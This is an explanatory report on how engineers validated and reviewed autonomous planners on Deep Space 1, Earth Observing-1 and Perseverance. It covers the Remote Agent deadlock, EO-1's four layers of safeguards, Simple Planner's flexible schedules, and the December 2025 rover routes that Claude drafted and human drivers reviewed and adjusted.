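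The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault. Each thread did some work, signalled the other and waited for a signal back. Before waiting, a thread checked a counter to see whether a signal had already arrived. The program did nothing to prevent a signal from arriving between the check and the wait:

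1. The first thread checks the counter and finds no new signal.
2. The second thread sends its signal.
3. The first thread, which has already made its check, goes to sleep and misses the signal.
4. The second thread waits for a reply that the first will send only after it wakes up.

Both threads then wait forever. The programmers had left out the critical section that would normally prevent this by stopping any signal from arriving between the check and the wait.

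A reviewer could not have found this fault by reading the plan, even by checking every ordering and start time it allowed. The plan correctly included the end of the thrust, but the engine kept running. The domain model described engines, cameras and turns, but not the threads of the program that would carry out the plan.

Running the plan in a simulator had not revealed the bug either. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the planner's lead developer, Nicola Muscettola, says that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The bug then appeared on the first attempt in space. If the runs on Earth had been independent and just like the flight, they would have implied with 95 per cent confidence that the bug affected fewer than about one run in 1,000.

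That probably happened because conditions in flight differed from those in the tests, though it could have been bad luck. Havelund and colleagues point out that thread timing is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. A fault that almost never occurs on one machine can be much more common on another.

### A method that could have found it

Model checking is better suited to finding faults of this kind. A model checker explores every order in which the threads of a simplified version of a program could run, including orders that would rarely occur in a test.

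Havelund and colleagues had applied the SPIN model checker to another part of the executive in 1997. It found five errors, one with exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. They were evaluating the method, though, and had no resources to check the whole program. The programmers wrote the faulty code after the evaluation ended.

After the deadlock, the group tried to find the bug over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and others built a model of it. By Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Several people also recognised the pattern from 1997, but they had only a suspicion until the checker produced a definite sequence of events.

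The 1997 model used for model checking took about twelve person-weeks to build, mostly because people had to simplify and translate the code by hand, which could have left some of the code's errors out of the model.

### New goals but no new code

The team wrote a correction on the day of the deadlock, designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused to send the correction, because they thought the team had not tested it enough. They considered a second deadlock unlikely in so short a run.

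The managers were willing to give Remote Agent new goals at two days' notice and let it run plans that nobody had seen, but they would not accept a small correction to its code. This makes sense if their confidence came from tests of the software, since new goals did not alter the program they had tested, as the correction would have. But the tests had missed the deadlock, so the managers were also relying on the run being short and on a contingency procedure.

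Another unexpected problem occurred in the second run, on 21 May, when a message about the ion engine's state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. This left Remote Agent with a wrong record of what the engine was doing, but the mismatch was harmless. Remote Agent then handled three more simulated failures and met the last of its objectives. The two runs lasted 29 hours and six hours.

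SOHO's operators had also acted on a mistaken understanding of their spacecraft, with far worse results. Remote Agent's developers knew it was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the engine's status at intervals would have solved the problem, but they had decided this was beyond the scope of a short experiment.

### Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1 tested onboard planning for much longer. Tran, Chien and colleagues write in *Safe Agents in Space* (2005) that the spacecraft's autonomy software had been running since 2003, while the *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* gives its start as January 2004.

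The software could analyse an image on board the satellite and schedule another if it found something interesting, such as an erupting volcano or a flood. A satellite in low orbit can typically communicate with the ground eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. If it had to wait for people to examine the first image and approve a second, it could miss the event.

The planner, CASPER, kept a schedule and continually repaired it, whereas Remote Agent made one complete plan at a time. When new information conflicted with the schedule, CASPER picked a conflict, tried a change that might remove it, and repeated this until no conflicts were left.

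CASPER passed its activities to a program called SCL, which turned them into commands. SCL checked the satellite's condition before issuing each command and checked afterwards that it had worked. The satellite's original flight software then applied its own protections and would reject a dangerous command from any source, including the ground.

### From a list of hazards to four layers of protection

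Before the software took control, experts on each of the satellite's subsystems studied the commands it could issue and listed the ways it might cause damage. For each hazard they proposed safeguards at four levels. The team built every safeguard that took a reasonable amount of effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples:

| Level | Instruments overheat because they stay on too long | Instruments point at the Sun |
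|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a switch-off follows each switch-on in time | Check the satellite's orientation while the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the switch-on and switch-off together, within the limit | Plans turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Switches off an instrument that has been on too long | Blocks a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Enters safe mode if the covers are open near the Sun |

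The operators' level resembles ordinary plan review, but the other three levels would still work if an operator missed something or never saw the plan. Operators could also cut the connection the autonomy software used to send commands. They continued to supply goals and watch telemetry during ground contacts.

People reviewed the model with particular care. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes meetings at which the satellite's engineers and operators checked it for wrong numbers and assumptions. The developers also gave CASPER old observation requests and compared its command sequences with those the ground team had written for the same requests. If CASPER put two commands in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint.

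Comparison with the ground team's old sequences could reveal knowledge that perhaps nobody had written down, but only about the kinds of work that people had already planned by hand.

### When two checks share a source

The developers generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This ensured that the two programs agreed, but it also allowed an error in the model to pass into the checks.

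An example from Cichy and colleagues shows how this could happen. They write that the cover of one instrument, Hyperion, must be open during calibration, and the comments in the code match. But the constraint itself and the check generated from it both require the cover's status to be "closed". This may be a mistake in the comments or a quirk in how the satellite reports its status, and there is no indication that it caused trouble. Because the model and the generated check match, a reviewer could find the discrepancy only by comparing the code with a description of its purpose.

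The flight software gave more independent protection because it predated CASPER, but the developers did not want to depend on that protection. They designed their tests mainly to show that the autonomy software would not endanger the satellite, and accepted that it might sometimes miss an observation.

### Four anomalies in orbit

Tran and colleagues report that most anomalies came from errors in the model. The mission had no testbed that closely matched the satellite, so the developers used simulators, some of which behaved differently from the real hardware. The paper describes four cases in detail.

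On 1 April 2004 the satellite photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and prepared the image for analysis. The preparation succeeded, but a timing bug in the flight software made it look like a failure, and both CASPER and SCL responded properly to that false information. CASPER had already committed to the first analysis and could not withdraw it, but SCL blocked the command. The second analysis was still an hour away, so CASPER removed it from the schedule.

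On 15 July 2004 SCL blocked the start of image transmission to the ground. The model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the right level before the transmitter came on, but those readings were valid only when it was on. The simulator had always shown the "on" values, so every test had passed. Operators started the transmission by hand. SCL had also blocked the erasure of the stored images because it had no confirmation that they had reached Earth.

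On 31 January 2005, operators held an unscheduled contact and switched on the transmitter themselves. CASPER was due to switch it on for the next contact, but its model did not allow switching on a transmitter that was already on, so CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting that contact. The operators switched the transmitter off afterwards, but CASPER did not restore the contact because the scheduled time was too close.

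On 26 February 2005 a camera cover closed as commanded, but the computer was so busy that SCL did not register the change. SCL sent the command again, which did no harm.

None of these anomalies endangered the satellite. In the first three, the software did less than it should have, and in the fourth it repeated a safe command. This is what the developers had intended, but four cases that they selected themselves can't establish how safe the system was. Such cases would also be easier to find, because people notice an unnecessary constraint as soon as it blocks something they wanted, whereas a missing constraint may go unnoticed until the satellite gets into a situation where it matters.

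Plan review would have helped with some of these problems more than others. A reviewer who saw the revised schedule in January 2005 would probably have asked why a ground contact had disappeared. The July 2004 plan looked entirely normal, and to spot the problem a reviewer would have had to know that the voltage reading was meaningless while the transmitter was off. The team dealt with both problems by removing the constraint from the model.

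### Testing the planner instead of each plan

The strongest reason to validate a planner in advance is that some plans are needed too soon for people to review them. During a simulated camera failure on Deep Space 1, Remote Agent needed a new plan to continue. Pandu Nayak, one of its managers, told JPL that a ground team would have taken days to produce one. Earth Observing-1 could follow up on an event in its own pictures only if people had decided beforehand what the software was allowed to do.

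Advance validation can also save effort, but only if the planner makes many plans. Remote Agent made a handful in flight, and people could have read those in much less than six work-weeks. Advance validation makes more sense on a satellite that needs new schedules every day for years, though each change to the model still requires more testing.

The weak point is how much of the planner's possible behaviour the tests cover. Remote Agent's planner never produced a faulty plan in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". A tester had picked many of the input values by intuition. The tests also stayed close to the scenarios the team expected to fly, and the late change to two days showed how quickly those expectations could change.

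Smith and colleagues worked out how many tests a much wider range of goals would need. Describing the goals would take about 140 parameters. Covering every pair of parameter values would take 175 tests with three values for each parameter, or 337 with five. These numbers are manageable, but the tests would still miss some faults that depend on a combination of three values. The team would also have to exclude impossible goals, or people would waste time investigating failures the planner didn't cause.

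They would have preferred to choose tests by analysing the domain model, for example by counting how many of its constraints the tests had used, and in what ways, or by finding goals that compete for the same resource and testing those together. They knew of no such measure for planners in 2000 and had no time to develop one.

The oracle could close part of the gap by also checking each real plan before the executive ran it. Even a plan unlike any in the tests would then be checked. The oracle would need room on the spacecraft's computer, and it could catch only violations of the requirements on its list. It would not have caught the deadlock, because that fault was in the executive.

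## Perseverance's onboard planner: approving a plan whose order and timing are not yet fixed

Remote Agent's plans ran without anyone on Earth reading them. The Perseverance team still reviews and approves every plan, but the rover now sets the exact start times, and sometimes the order of activities, after the plan arrives.

The mission calls this system Simple Planner. It combines the Onboard Planner, which runs on the rover, with the tools people use on Earth to prepare and check its plans. The team has used it for normal operations since 5 October 2023. Hazelrig and colleagues note that two earlier missions considered similar ideas but did not adopt them. In 2007 engineers proposed putting CASPER, the planner from Earth Observing-1, on Spirit and Opportunity, but the proposal was not approved. Curiosity's designers evaluated an onboard scheduler and left it out.

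### From a master sequence to a plan file

Perseverance used to run a master sequence with a fixed time for every step. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, give this example:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 11:42:03 | Wake the computer |
| 11:50:42 | Manage heating |
| 11:54:30 | Start remote science |
| 13:05:38 | Clean up after remote science |
| 13:12:34 | Start the drive |
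| 15:10:21 | Clean up after the drive |
| 15:19:50 | Start post-drive images |
| 15:53:54 | Clean up after the images |
| 15:59:12 | Shut down the computer |

Remote science, which uses the instruments on the rover's mast, should take 53 minutes here, but the sequence reserves 71. Reserving extra time was normal. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took, on average, 28 per cent less time than predicted.

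The plan file that replaced the master sequence has an entry for each activity, with its priority, expected duration, power use, heating needs and permitted times. In the example, remote science has a window from 11:30 to 13:30. The drive must come after remote science, needs warm wheel motors and can't overlap a radio pass. The images must come after the drive. The file has no entries for heating, waking or shutting down, because the planner adds those on Mars.

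A reviewer can be certain that the images in a plan file will follow the drive only if a person or program has entered that constraint. In a master sequence, the times alone set the order, with the drive at 13:12:34 and the images at 15:19:50, even if nobody has written down that the images must come after the drive.

### How the rover makes its schedule

The Onboard Planner schedules activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the permitted times and removes those that would drain the battery too far, draw too much power or violate a dependency on another activity. It then places the activity in one of the remaining intervals and never moves it afterward. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, acknowledges that this "greedy" method can miss schedules that a longer search would find. The developers accepted this limitation because the rover's processor runs at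 only 133 MHz and has about 90 software tasks to handle. During the first year, the planner took six seconds on average to make a schedule.

A second program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and starts the activities. It can start the next activity early if the rover is idle and the activity is ready, or wait if the hardware is still too cold. If the delay grows too long, the controller drops that start time and the planner makes a new schedule.

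Suppose that remote science in the example takes 40 minutes instead of 53. Under the master sequence, the rover would finish at 12:34 and then sit awake for 38 minutes until its drive. With the Onboard Planner, the afternoon might go like this (the times are invented):

1. At 11:54 remote science starts. The planner has scheduled the drive for 12:48, just after the expected finish.
2. At 12:34 remote science ends. This is early enough to trigger a new schedule, which puts the drive at 12:44, when the wheel motors should be warm.
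3. At 12:40 the motors reach their temperature, and the controller starts the drive four minutes ahead of the new schedule.
4. The drive ends at 14:20, and the rover takes its images until 14:50.
5. The battery has charge to spare, so the rover records a 15-minute film of passing dust devils, which the team had marked as optional.
6. At 15:05 the computer shuts down, 54 minutes earlier than in the master sequence.

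The predicted schedule that morning showed the drive at 12:48, but the reviewer had approved the windows and dependencies, and the rover kept to all of them.

Delaying an activity can be as useful as starting it early. On sol 1250, near the coldest part of the year, the arm's wrist took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the models predicted. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* that the planner delayed the arm activity, and that the constraints on later activities left enough room for the delay. Under the master sequence, the arm would have tried to move while cold and the activity would have failed, as had happened eight times between sols 142 and 777. The delay saved the arm activity and a drive, and the team avoided spending two planning cycles on recovery.

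### Holding the order, then letting it change

The team introduced the planner's flexibility in two phases. In the first, SP1, activities could shrink, grow, start early or start late, but their order stayed the same. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, compares this to an accordion. The ground tools automatically added dependencies to every plan to keep the activities in order. They also limited how far an activity could move. Connell and colleagues say the extra work was worthwhile because it built trust and let the team test the features in stages.

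The second phase, SP2, let the rover reorder activities within the team's constraints and add optional activities. The team had the features it wanted by May 2024. It left several others switched off because they weren't worth the effort of testing, including "switch groups", which would have let the rover choose between alternative versions of an activity.

The dependencies in a plan file are more varied than the ordering commitments of a textbook partial-order plan. Parjan and Gaines describe three that activity B can have on activity A:

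| B requires A to have | A succeeds | A runs but fails | A never gets a place in the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with success | B can run | B can't run | B can't run |
| Finished | B can run | B can run | B can't run |
| Finished or not been scheduled | B can run | B can run | B can run |

The strictest of these dependencies resembles a causal link, because B depends on something A achieves. The loosest prevents B from going before A but still allows B if A is dropped from the schedule. This is useful when B is a photograph that has nothing to do with A. It would be a bad choice for a drive that requires the arm to be stowed first, because if the arm activity were dropped, the dependency would no longer prevent the drive.

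All three dependencies look identical on a predicted timeline where everything succeeds, so a reviewer has to check which one the plan uses. Parjan and Gaines report a combination for drives in which one earlier activity must succeed and another only has to finish.

### From every outcome to the most likely one

The team checks a plan with two programs before sending it. Copilot, the planner's counterpart on the ground, uses the same underlying algorithms to predict a schedule and generates the plan file. SSim, a simulator built from the rover's flight software, then checks the file and simulates the sol, including the points when the planner would reschedule.

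SSim starts from the rover's latest telemetry but, like Copilot, works from predicted battery levels and temperatures, which may differ from the actual ones. According to Connell and colleagues, it also reschedules at different moments from the rover because activities take different lengths of time in the simulation than on the rover. Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that in flight the planner has made between 5 and 55 schedules per sol, averaging about 16.

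The engineers first intended to deal with this uncertainty by simulating every way the sol might unfold, an idea Hazelrig and colleagues call "Simulate the Multiverse". The team would have reviewed the outcomes, changed the plan to prevent the bad ones, and then approved it. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues later proposed much the same process for other autonomous spacecraft.

Perseverance's team ended up simulating only the most likely case. People fix any real problem the simulation reveals, then approve the plan and send it.

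Hazelrig and colleagues defend the change mainly by arguing that a rover's day can vary little. Three instruments share the mast, so they must take turns. Three more share the turret at the end of the arm, and the mast can't be in use while the arm places them. Most cameras work only in daylight, and the team promises not to drive the rover blind at night. Scientists' time windows and the limits on parallel activities rule out many of the remaining combinations.

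The team also can't write and check enough sequences in one shift to prepare alternative plans for the day, so it doesn't give the rover a choice between, say, driving and drilling. Hazelrig and colleagues say the constraints are generally enough to determine how the day will go, even when some activities change order.

They also argue that the simulation is only one of several protections. The sequences contain their own limits, the flight software settles conflicts between activities that need the same hardware, and fault responses stop an activity that goes wrong.

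### Does one timeline tell a reviewer enough?

A predicted schedule gives one possible order of the plan's activities, with one set of durations. As the invented rover's faulty plan showed, having few possible orders is not very reassuring by itself. It helps if the team can examine every order, or if the constraints rule out the dangerous ones.

This was a small problem during SP1, because the added dependencies kept the order that people had seen and only the timing could differ. SP2 is harder. Three mast observations that can go in any order have six possible orders, and if each is also optional, eight combinations of them might run. An engineer can think through this many cases for one part of the day, but would be less likely to notice a missing dependency between two activities that always appear in the right order on the screen.

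If nobody has entered a constraint that the arm must be stowed before driving, Copilot and the Onboard Planner would both accept a schedule with the drive first, since they work from the same constraints. SSim might expose the mistake because it contains real flight software, but only if the drive came first in the case it simulated.

On Mars, the flight software might still block the drive. Gaines says the Onboard Planner runs on top of the rover's existing protections against human command errors, which include checks on activity constraints and fault monitors for power, battery charge and temperature. The planner can't operate a motor directly or control the communication windows. If the arm rule is among the onboard checks, the mistake wouldn't damage the arm, but the team would lose a drive and perhaps some days to recovery.

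The case for simulating one timeline is therefore fairly good for the rover's safety but weaker for the day's science, because the onboard protections do not save an observation that the planner drops.

The planner could drop an observation on a day that goes better than predicted. In an invented example, a 30-minute film has high priority and can run at any time in the afternoon once its camera is warm. A 10-minute photograph has lower priority and must start between 12:00 and 12:20. Both need the mast. The team expects the camera to be warm at 12:20, so the predicted schedule has the photograph at 12:00 and the film at 12:20.

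The morning turns out warm, and at 11:50 the planner makes a new schedule in which the camera is ready at 12:05. It places the film first because of its priority, from 12:05 to 12:35. The photograph no longer fits before the film, and by 12:35 it is too late to take it. A person would delay the film by five minutes, but the planner doesn't go back to move the film.

A test for dynamic controllability wouldn't find this fault, because there is a way of choosing start times that works, which is to take the photograph first. The greedy planner doesn't choose it. Running Copilot a second time with a warmer morning would reveal the problem, and the team could then require the film to follow the photograph. A few such runs, with activities ending early or hardware warming quickly, would take far less computation than the multiverse and cover some of the possibilities that the most likely case leaves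 out.

### The flight rules

When Perseverance landed in February 2021, software checked about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules. Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the process as "heavily manual, every team for themselves", and say that some of the automated rules had been written in a hurry. The rover was still using master sequences then, more than two and a half years before it began using Simple Planner.

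Flexible plans make some manual checks harder than others. A reviewer can check a rule about the contents of one sequence, such as a limit on how far a joint may turn, without knowing when the sequence will run, but a rule about two activities may depend on their timing. Someone who checks "never do X before Y" by looking at start times has checked only the predicted schedule. It is safer to look for a dependency that forces Y to come first, and to confirm that the dependency still works if Y fails or never runs. Hazelrig and colleagues don't say how many of the 800 rules concern order.

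Parjan and Gaines report that testing for the onboard planner's first release uncovered 57 anomalies. Engineers fixed some in the software and worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule for the daily planners to follow. Adding a rule is quicker than changing the software, but it gives people one more thing to check every day.

### Tests, rehearsals and a way back

The developers did most of the software testing for SP1 in spring 2022, after the rover had spent more than a year on Mars. They organised the tests around individual abilities, such as heating, waking and handling dependencies. They also made plan files from master-sequence plans that the rover had already run. Reich and Chien report 182 completed test cases. They consider this approach more suitable than the scenario-based testing used for Earth Observing-1, because a rover's activities and surroundings are less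 predictable than a satellite's.

The team dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a program runs a plan many times with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien say hundreds of real plans and their measurements had made it unnecessary, though it would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing. Those plans are good evidence of what the rover usually does, but they offer less evidence about the orders a planner might choose, because people had fixed the order of every plan in advance.

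Two larger tests in July and November 2022 used the rover's near-identical twin on Earth. Perseverance itself then tried the planner in three steps between May and July 2023:

- For about 30 minutes, the planner controlled dummy activities that moved nothing. It started some early or late and stopped those that ran too long.
- It then handled sleep, heating and communication windows, again with dummy activities.
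- In the last trial it ran a whole sol of real science and engineering work.

In August the team held a two-week rehearsal, partly on people's days off, while the actual mission continued. They made a plan, ran it on the twin, and used the resulting data to plan the next sol. Waldram reports that the rehearsal met nearly all its objectives but only partly succeeded with heating that continued from one plan into the next. More than 150 people also took part in a seven-session course lasting over ten hours. For about the first six months of operations, each planning team included a specialist in the new planner, who helped check its plans and reconstructed what the rover had done with them.

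The team had also decided beforehand what would make it go back to master sequences. Hazelrig and colleagues list the criteria:

- **Long shifts.** Ten hours was acceptable on the first day if the cause looked like a one-off. Several single-sol plans in a row at 8 to 8.5 hours would lead to a reassessment.
- **Too many workarounds.** The team would multiply the complexity of each workaround by how long it would last, then add up the burden on each role and on the whole shift.
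- **Problems with SSim** that left a gap in the checking of commands.
- **Odd thermal behaviour.** Almost any sign of trouble with heating would probably be enough.

Two of the four concern the people on the shift, which seems sensible because even a planner that works perfectly can exhaust the reviewers who check its plans. By March 2025 the team had not gone back to master sequences for normal planning. It still used them after safe mode and during software updates, and it had returned to them while the Sun blocked communication with Mars.

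### What surprised the operators

Some activities disappeared from the schedule for no apparent reason. Heating was the usual cause. If the planner predicted a longer hardware warm-up, it moved the activity later, and an activity with a narrow time window could miss it. Hazelrig and colleagues call these "nuisance" drops.

Preventing a drop by hand was tedious and required understanding the details of the flight software, so the developers automated the fix. Chien explains that if a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes before it. The helper makes the rover wake up and start heating sooner, which uses some extra energy.

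Other thermal workarounds in the flight software reduced the margins, sometimes below zero, and users couldn't see them. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the rover therefore occasionally seemed to break the laws of physics. The tactical planners who used MAPGEN had much the same trouble with orderings that the program didn't display.

The planner's choices were also simpler than people expected. About nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as its window allows, though an experienced operator might assume that the rover would wait for a warmer hour to save on heating. The trainers taught people to expect early starts, and the developers added a tool, used on Earth, that narrows the windows to save energy.

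The rover repeatedly had more power than the plan predicted. The mission had three conflicting power models, and the one used for planning was pessimistic. Verma and colleagues found that the battery's charge in flight always stayed more than 12 percentage points above the lower limit, although the predicted charge regularly reached that limit. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90 per cent.

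Operators found a way around the pessimistic model, a practice that Hazelrig and colleagues classify as "Lie". Optional activities don't count against the predicted energy, so a team can mark an activity as optional and add it to a plan that appears to have no power left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully. A reviewer should therefore examine an optional activity as carefully as a mandatory one, since it will almost certainly run.

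These surprises rarely led to serious trouble. Between the planner's introduction and March 2025, the mission recorded 159 incidents, 25 of which involved Simple Planner in some way. Far more of the 25 were caught on the ground, including in SSim, than on the rover. Six of the 25 concerned failed activities, and Waldram attributes more than half of those six to flaws in the heating data that the team prepares for the planner. Scripts produce that data, but people must review it by hand, a review he describes as "prone to operator error".

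### Finding out why

When Copilot can't schedule an activity, people can use a tool called CrossCheck to look for the reason. It shows the steps the ground scheduler took to build the schedule and gives an explanation. The team can then widen a window, change a priority or remove something before the plan goes to Mars.

The greedy method probably makes such explanations easier to produce than they were for MAPGEN, whose conflict reports could list hundreds of constraints. The scheduler places one activity at a time and never revises a placement, so to explain a failure, a tool only has to show which constraints and earlier placements left no time for the activity. Connell and colleagues don't report testing how well people understand CrossCheck's explanations.

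CrossCheck explains the schedule made on Earth, which may not be the one that ran. To review the one that ran, the team uses a dashboard of the schedules the rover made during the sol and a program called AutoRML, which copies the approved plan and replaces the predicted times with the actual ones. For harder cases, engineers can rerun the planner's code from the conditions recorded on Mars and trace each decision. The approved plan used to be an adequate record of what the rover had done, but the team now needs the version with actual times to assess the sol and to give SSim a starting point for the next plan.

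### Energy, time and distance

By 25 September 2025, the Onboard Planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had made 10,688 schedules, or about 28 for each plan that people approved. These totals come from Chien, whose group at JPL helped develop the planner. All the published results come from JPL, most of them from people who worked on the system.

The most detailed energy figures come from Verma and colleagues, who operate the rover's wheels and arm, although one of them was also an engineer on the planner. In its first year, the planner saved about 10 per cent of the electricity from the rover's nuclear generator, mainly by letting the computer sleep and by heating hardware for less time. About half of the saved energy, more than twice what the rover used for driving, was wasted because the battery was already full or the team had not planned enough work to use it.

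Some of the planner's clearest benefits came when activities failed. On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a rock sample stopped partway through. The planner cancelled the remaining heating and shut down the computer, which saved nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge each time. The team could try again without using a sol to recharge, and the third attempt succeeded.

Verma and colleagues also credit the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year, including up to 75 metres in a single drive. They caution that nobody can reliably reconstruct what the mission would have done with master sequences, because each day's plan depends on where the previous one ended. Chien estimates that optional activities increased the number of activities the rover carried out by about 7.7 per cent.

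Planning has become faster too. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives an average planning time of 6.5 hours. Hazelrig and colleagues reported in March 2025 that single-sol plans took less than six hours, about an hour less than when the planner was introduced but still longer than the mission's five-hour goal. How much of the improvement came from the planner is hard to tell, because the team was also gaining experience and improving its other tools.

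The time available for review also depends on how many people can do it. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that 25 people, or 53.2 per cent of the robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40 per cent of them. During the same period, on 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest drive any rover had made in one sol. The operators had arranged for it to set off as soon as its motors were warm.

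## Perseverance's December 2025 drives: routes planned by Claude and reviewed by engineers

Perseverance's Onboard Planner can choose when a drive starts, but engineers known as rover drivers normally plan the route. On 8 and 10 December 2025 the rover followed routes that Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, had mostly drafted. Engineers reviewed Claude's plans and made some changes before the team sent the plans to Mars. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

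### Why people plan the route

Drivers plan a route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover moves on to its next instructions. Between waypoints, Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, can steer around obstacles. But AutoNav has only the rover's own view of the ground and can't plan far ahead, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. On its own, it might steer around several boulders and reach a dead end that was visible from orbit.

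A bad route can end a mission. Spirit drove into soft sand in 2009 and stayed there until it lost power, although engineers spent months trying to free it (Astronomy, *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*, 2026). *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) gives Spirit's entrapment as part of the reason drivers still plan so carefully.

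### How Claude drafted the routes

Claude is a general-purpose model, so JPL's engineers first collected data and lessons from their years of driving the rover. They supplied this material through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The drafting then went roughly like this:

1. Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on an orbiter, along with data on the steepness of the ground.
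2. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path.
4. It criticised the path and revised the waypoints.
5. It wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

The published accounts are not quite consistent about the waypoints. NASA describes a map showing seven waypoints on the 10 December route, about one every 35 metres, but ten-metre segments would need about 25. Perhaps someone merged the straighter stretches, or perhaps the map omits some waypoints.

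Reviewers could check less in advance with Claude than with the planners in earlier sections. Engineers could inspect Remote Agent's domain model and test whether its planner satisfied every constraint in it. Claude could use the drivers' experience, but nothing published suggests that it had to follow a formal model. Even if that experience included a lesson about sand, a reviewer still had to check each route to see whether Claude had applied it.

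### From the simulator to the rover's own steering

The team ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports that JPL also tried the waypoints on its full-scale physical model of Perseverance, but JPL mentions only the virtual replica in its own account.

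The figure of 500,000 measures how much the simulator computes, not how many ways a route can go wrong. The count could include the position of every joint and still leave out a patch of loose sand. A simulator can predict a hazard only if the hazard is in its terrain map, and neither organisation has said which terrain data the simulator used. If the map came from the same orbital images Claude had, the simulation would have had the same gaps.

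The drivers then reviewed the plans and, according to Anthropic, found that they needed only minor changes. Astronomy reports "a few manual tweaks" between the simulation and transmission. If so, the route sent to Mars differed slightly from the one that passed the simulation, and the team would have needed to simulate the edited version too. It probably did, since Perseverance's commands normally go through simulation before uplink, but the published accounts don't mention a second run.

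AutoNav was also restricted to choosing paths inside "keep-in zones", which NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows as pale green boxes along the 10 December route. A keep-in zone limits position much as a time window limits timing in a flexible plan, and whoever approves the zone approves every path the software might take through it. A driver therefore has to examine the whole zone, and look hardest for dangers that AutoNav wouldn't recognise. NASA doesn't say in the caption who drew the zones.

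A zone also protects the rover only if the rover's estimate of its position is good, and that estimate gets worse as it drives. Universe Today reproduces a map of a 655-metre journey on which the uncertainty grew to almost 33 metres, about 5 per cent of the distance. At the same rate, it would reach about 12 metres by the end of a 246-metre drive. A rover could then leave its zone while its software still calculated a position inside it.

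During the drive, AutoNav made the final decisions. It builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of camera images and picks safe arcs around rocks and steep ground while the rover is moving (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). Drivers can study those decisions only afterwards, using replays to work out why the software chose one path over another. JPL's animation *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* is one such replay, and shows the alternative paths the software evaluated at each moment of the 10 December drive.

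On 10 December the rover's track followed the planned route very closely. AutoNav apparently had little need to depart from it, which is good evidence that the route was drivable. The drive took two and a half hours and averaged about 98 metres an hour. The rover's record drive in June averaged about 94 metres an hour, based on figures in JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The two drives crossed different terrain, so comparing their speeds can't show whether Claude's route was faster or slower than a human driver's would have been.

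### The sand ripples

Anthropic has described one of the drivers' changes, made where the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, that showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. They decided to "split the route more precisely" there, which probably means they divided it into shorter segments.

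Shorter segments help when a corridor bends, because halving a segment's length cuts its deviation from the centre line to about a quarter. In an invented example, a rover 3 metres wide drives through a corridor 5 metres wide, with 1 metre to spare on each side. The corridor curves with a radius of 25 metres, and all the waypoints are on its centre line. If the waypoints are 20 metres apart, a straight line between two of them strays about 2.1 metres from the centre, and the wheels on one side run more than a metre into the sand. If they are 10 metres apart, the line strays about half a metre and the rover stays clear of the sand.

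The drivers improved the route because they had information that Claude lacked. A second review of the orbital images, by a person or another AI model, would probably not have been enough. Claude had already criticised its own draft, but it used the same images. Similarly, on Earth Observing-1, checks that engineers generated from the planner's model could contain the same errors as the model.

According to JPL's announcement, Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. But the drivers also had the ground-level photographs, which Claude did not, so JPL may be referring only to the orbital images and slope data, which people would also use to plan the more distant parts of a route.

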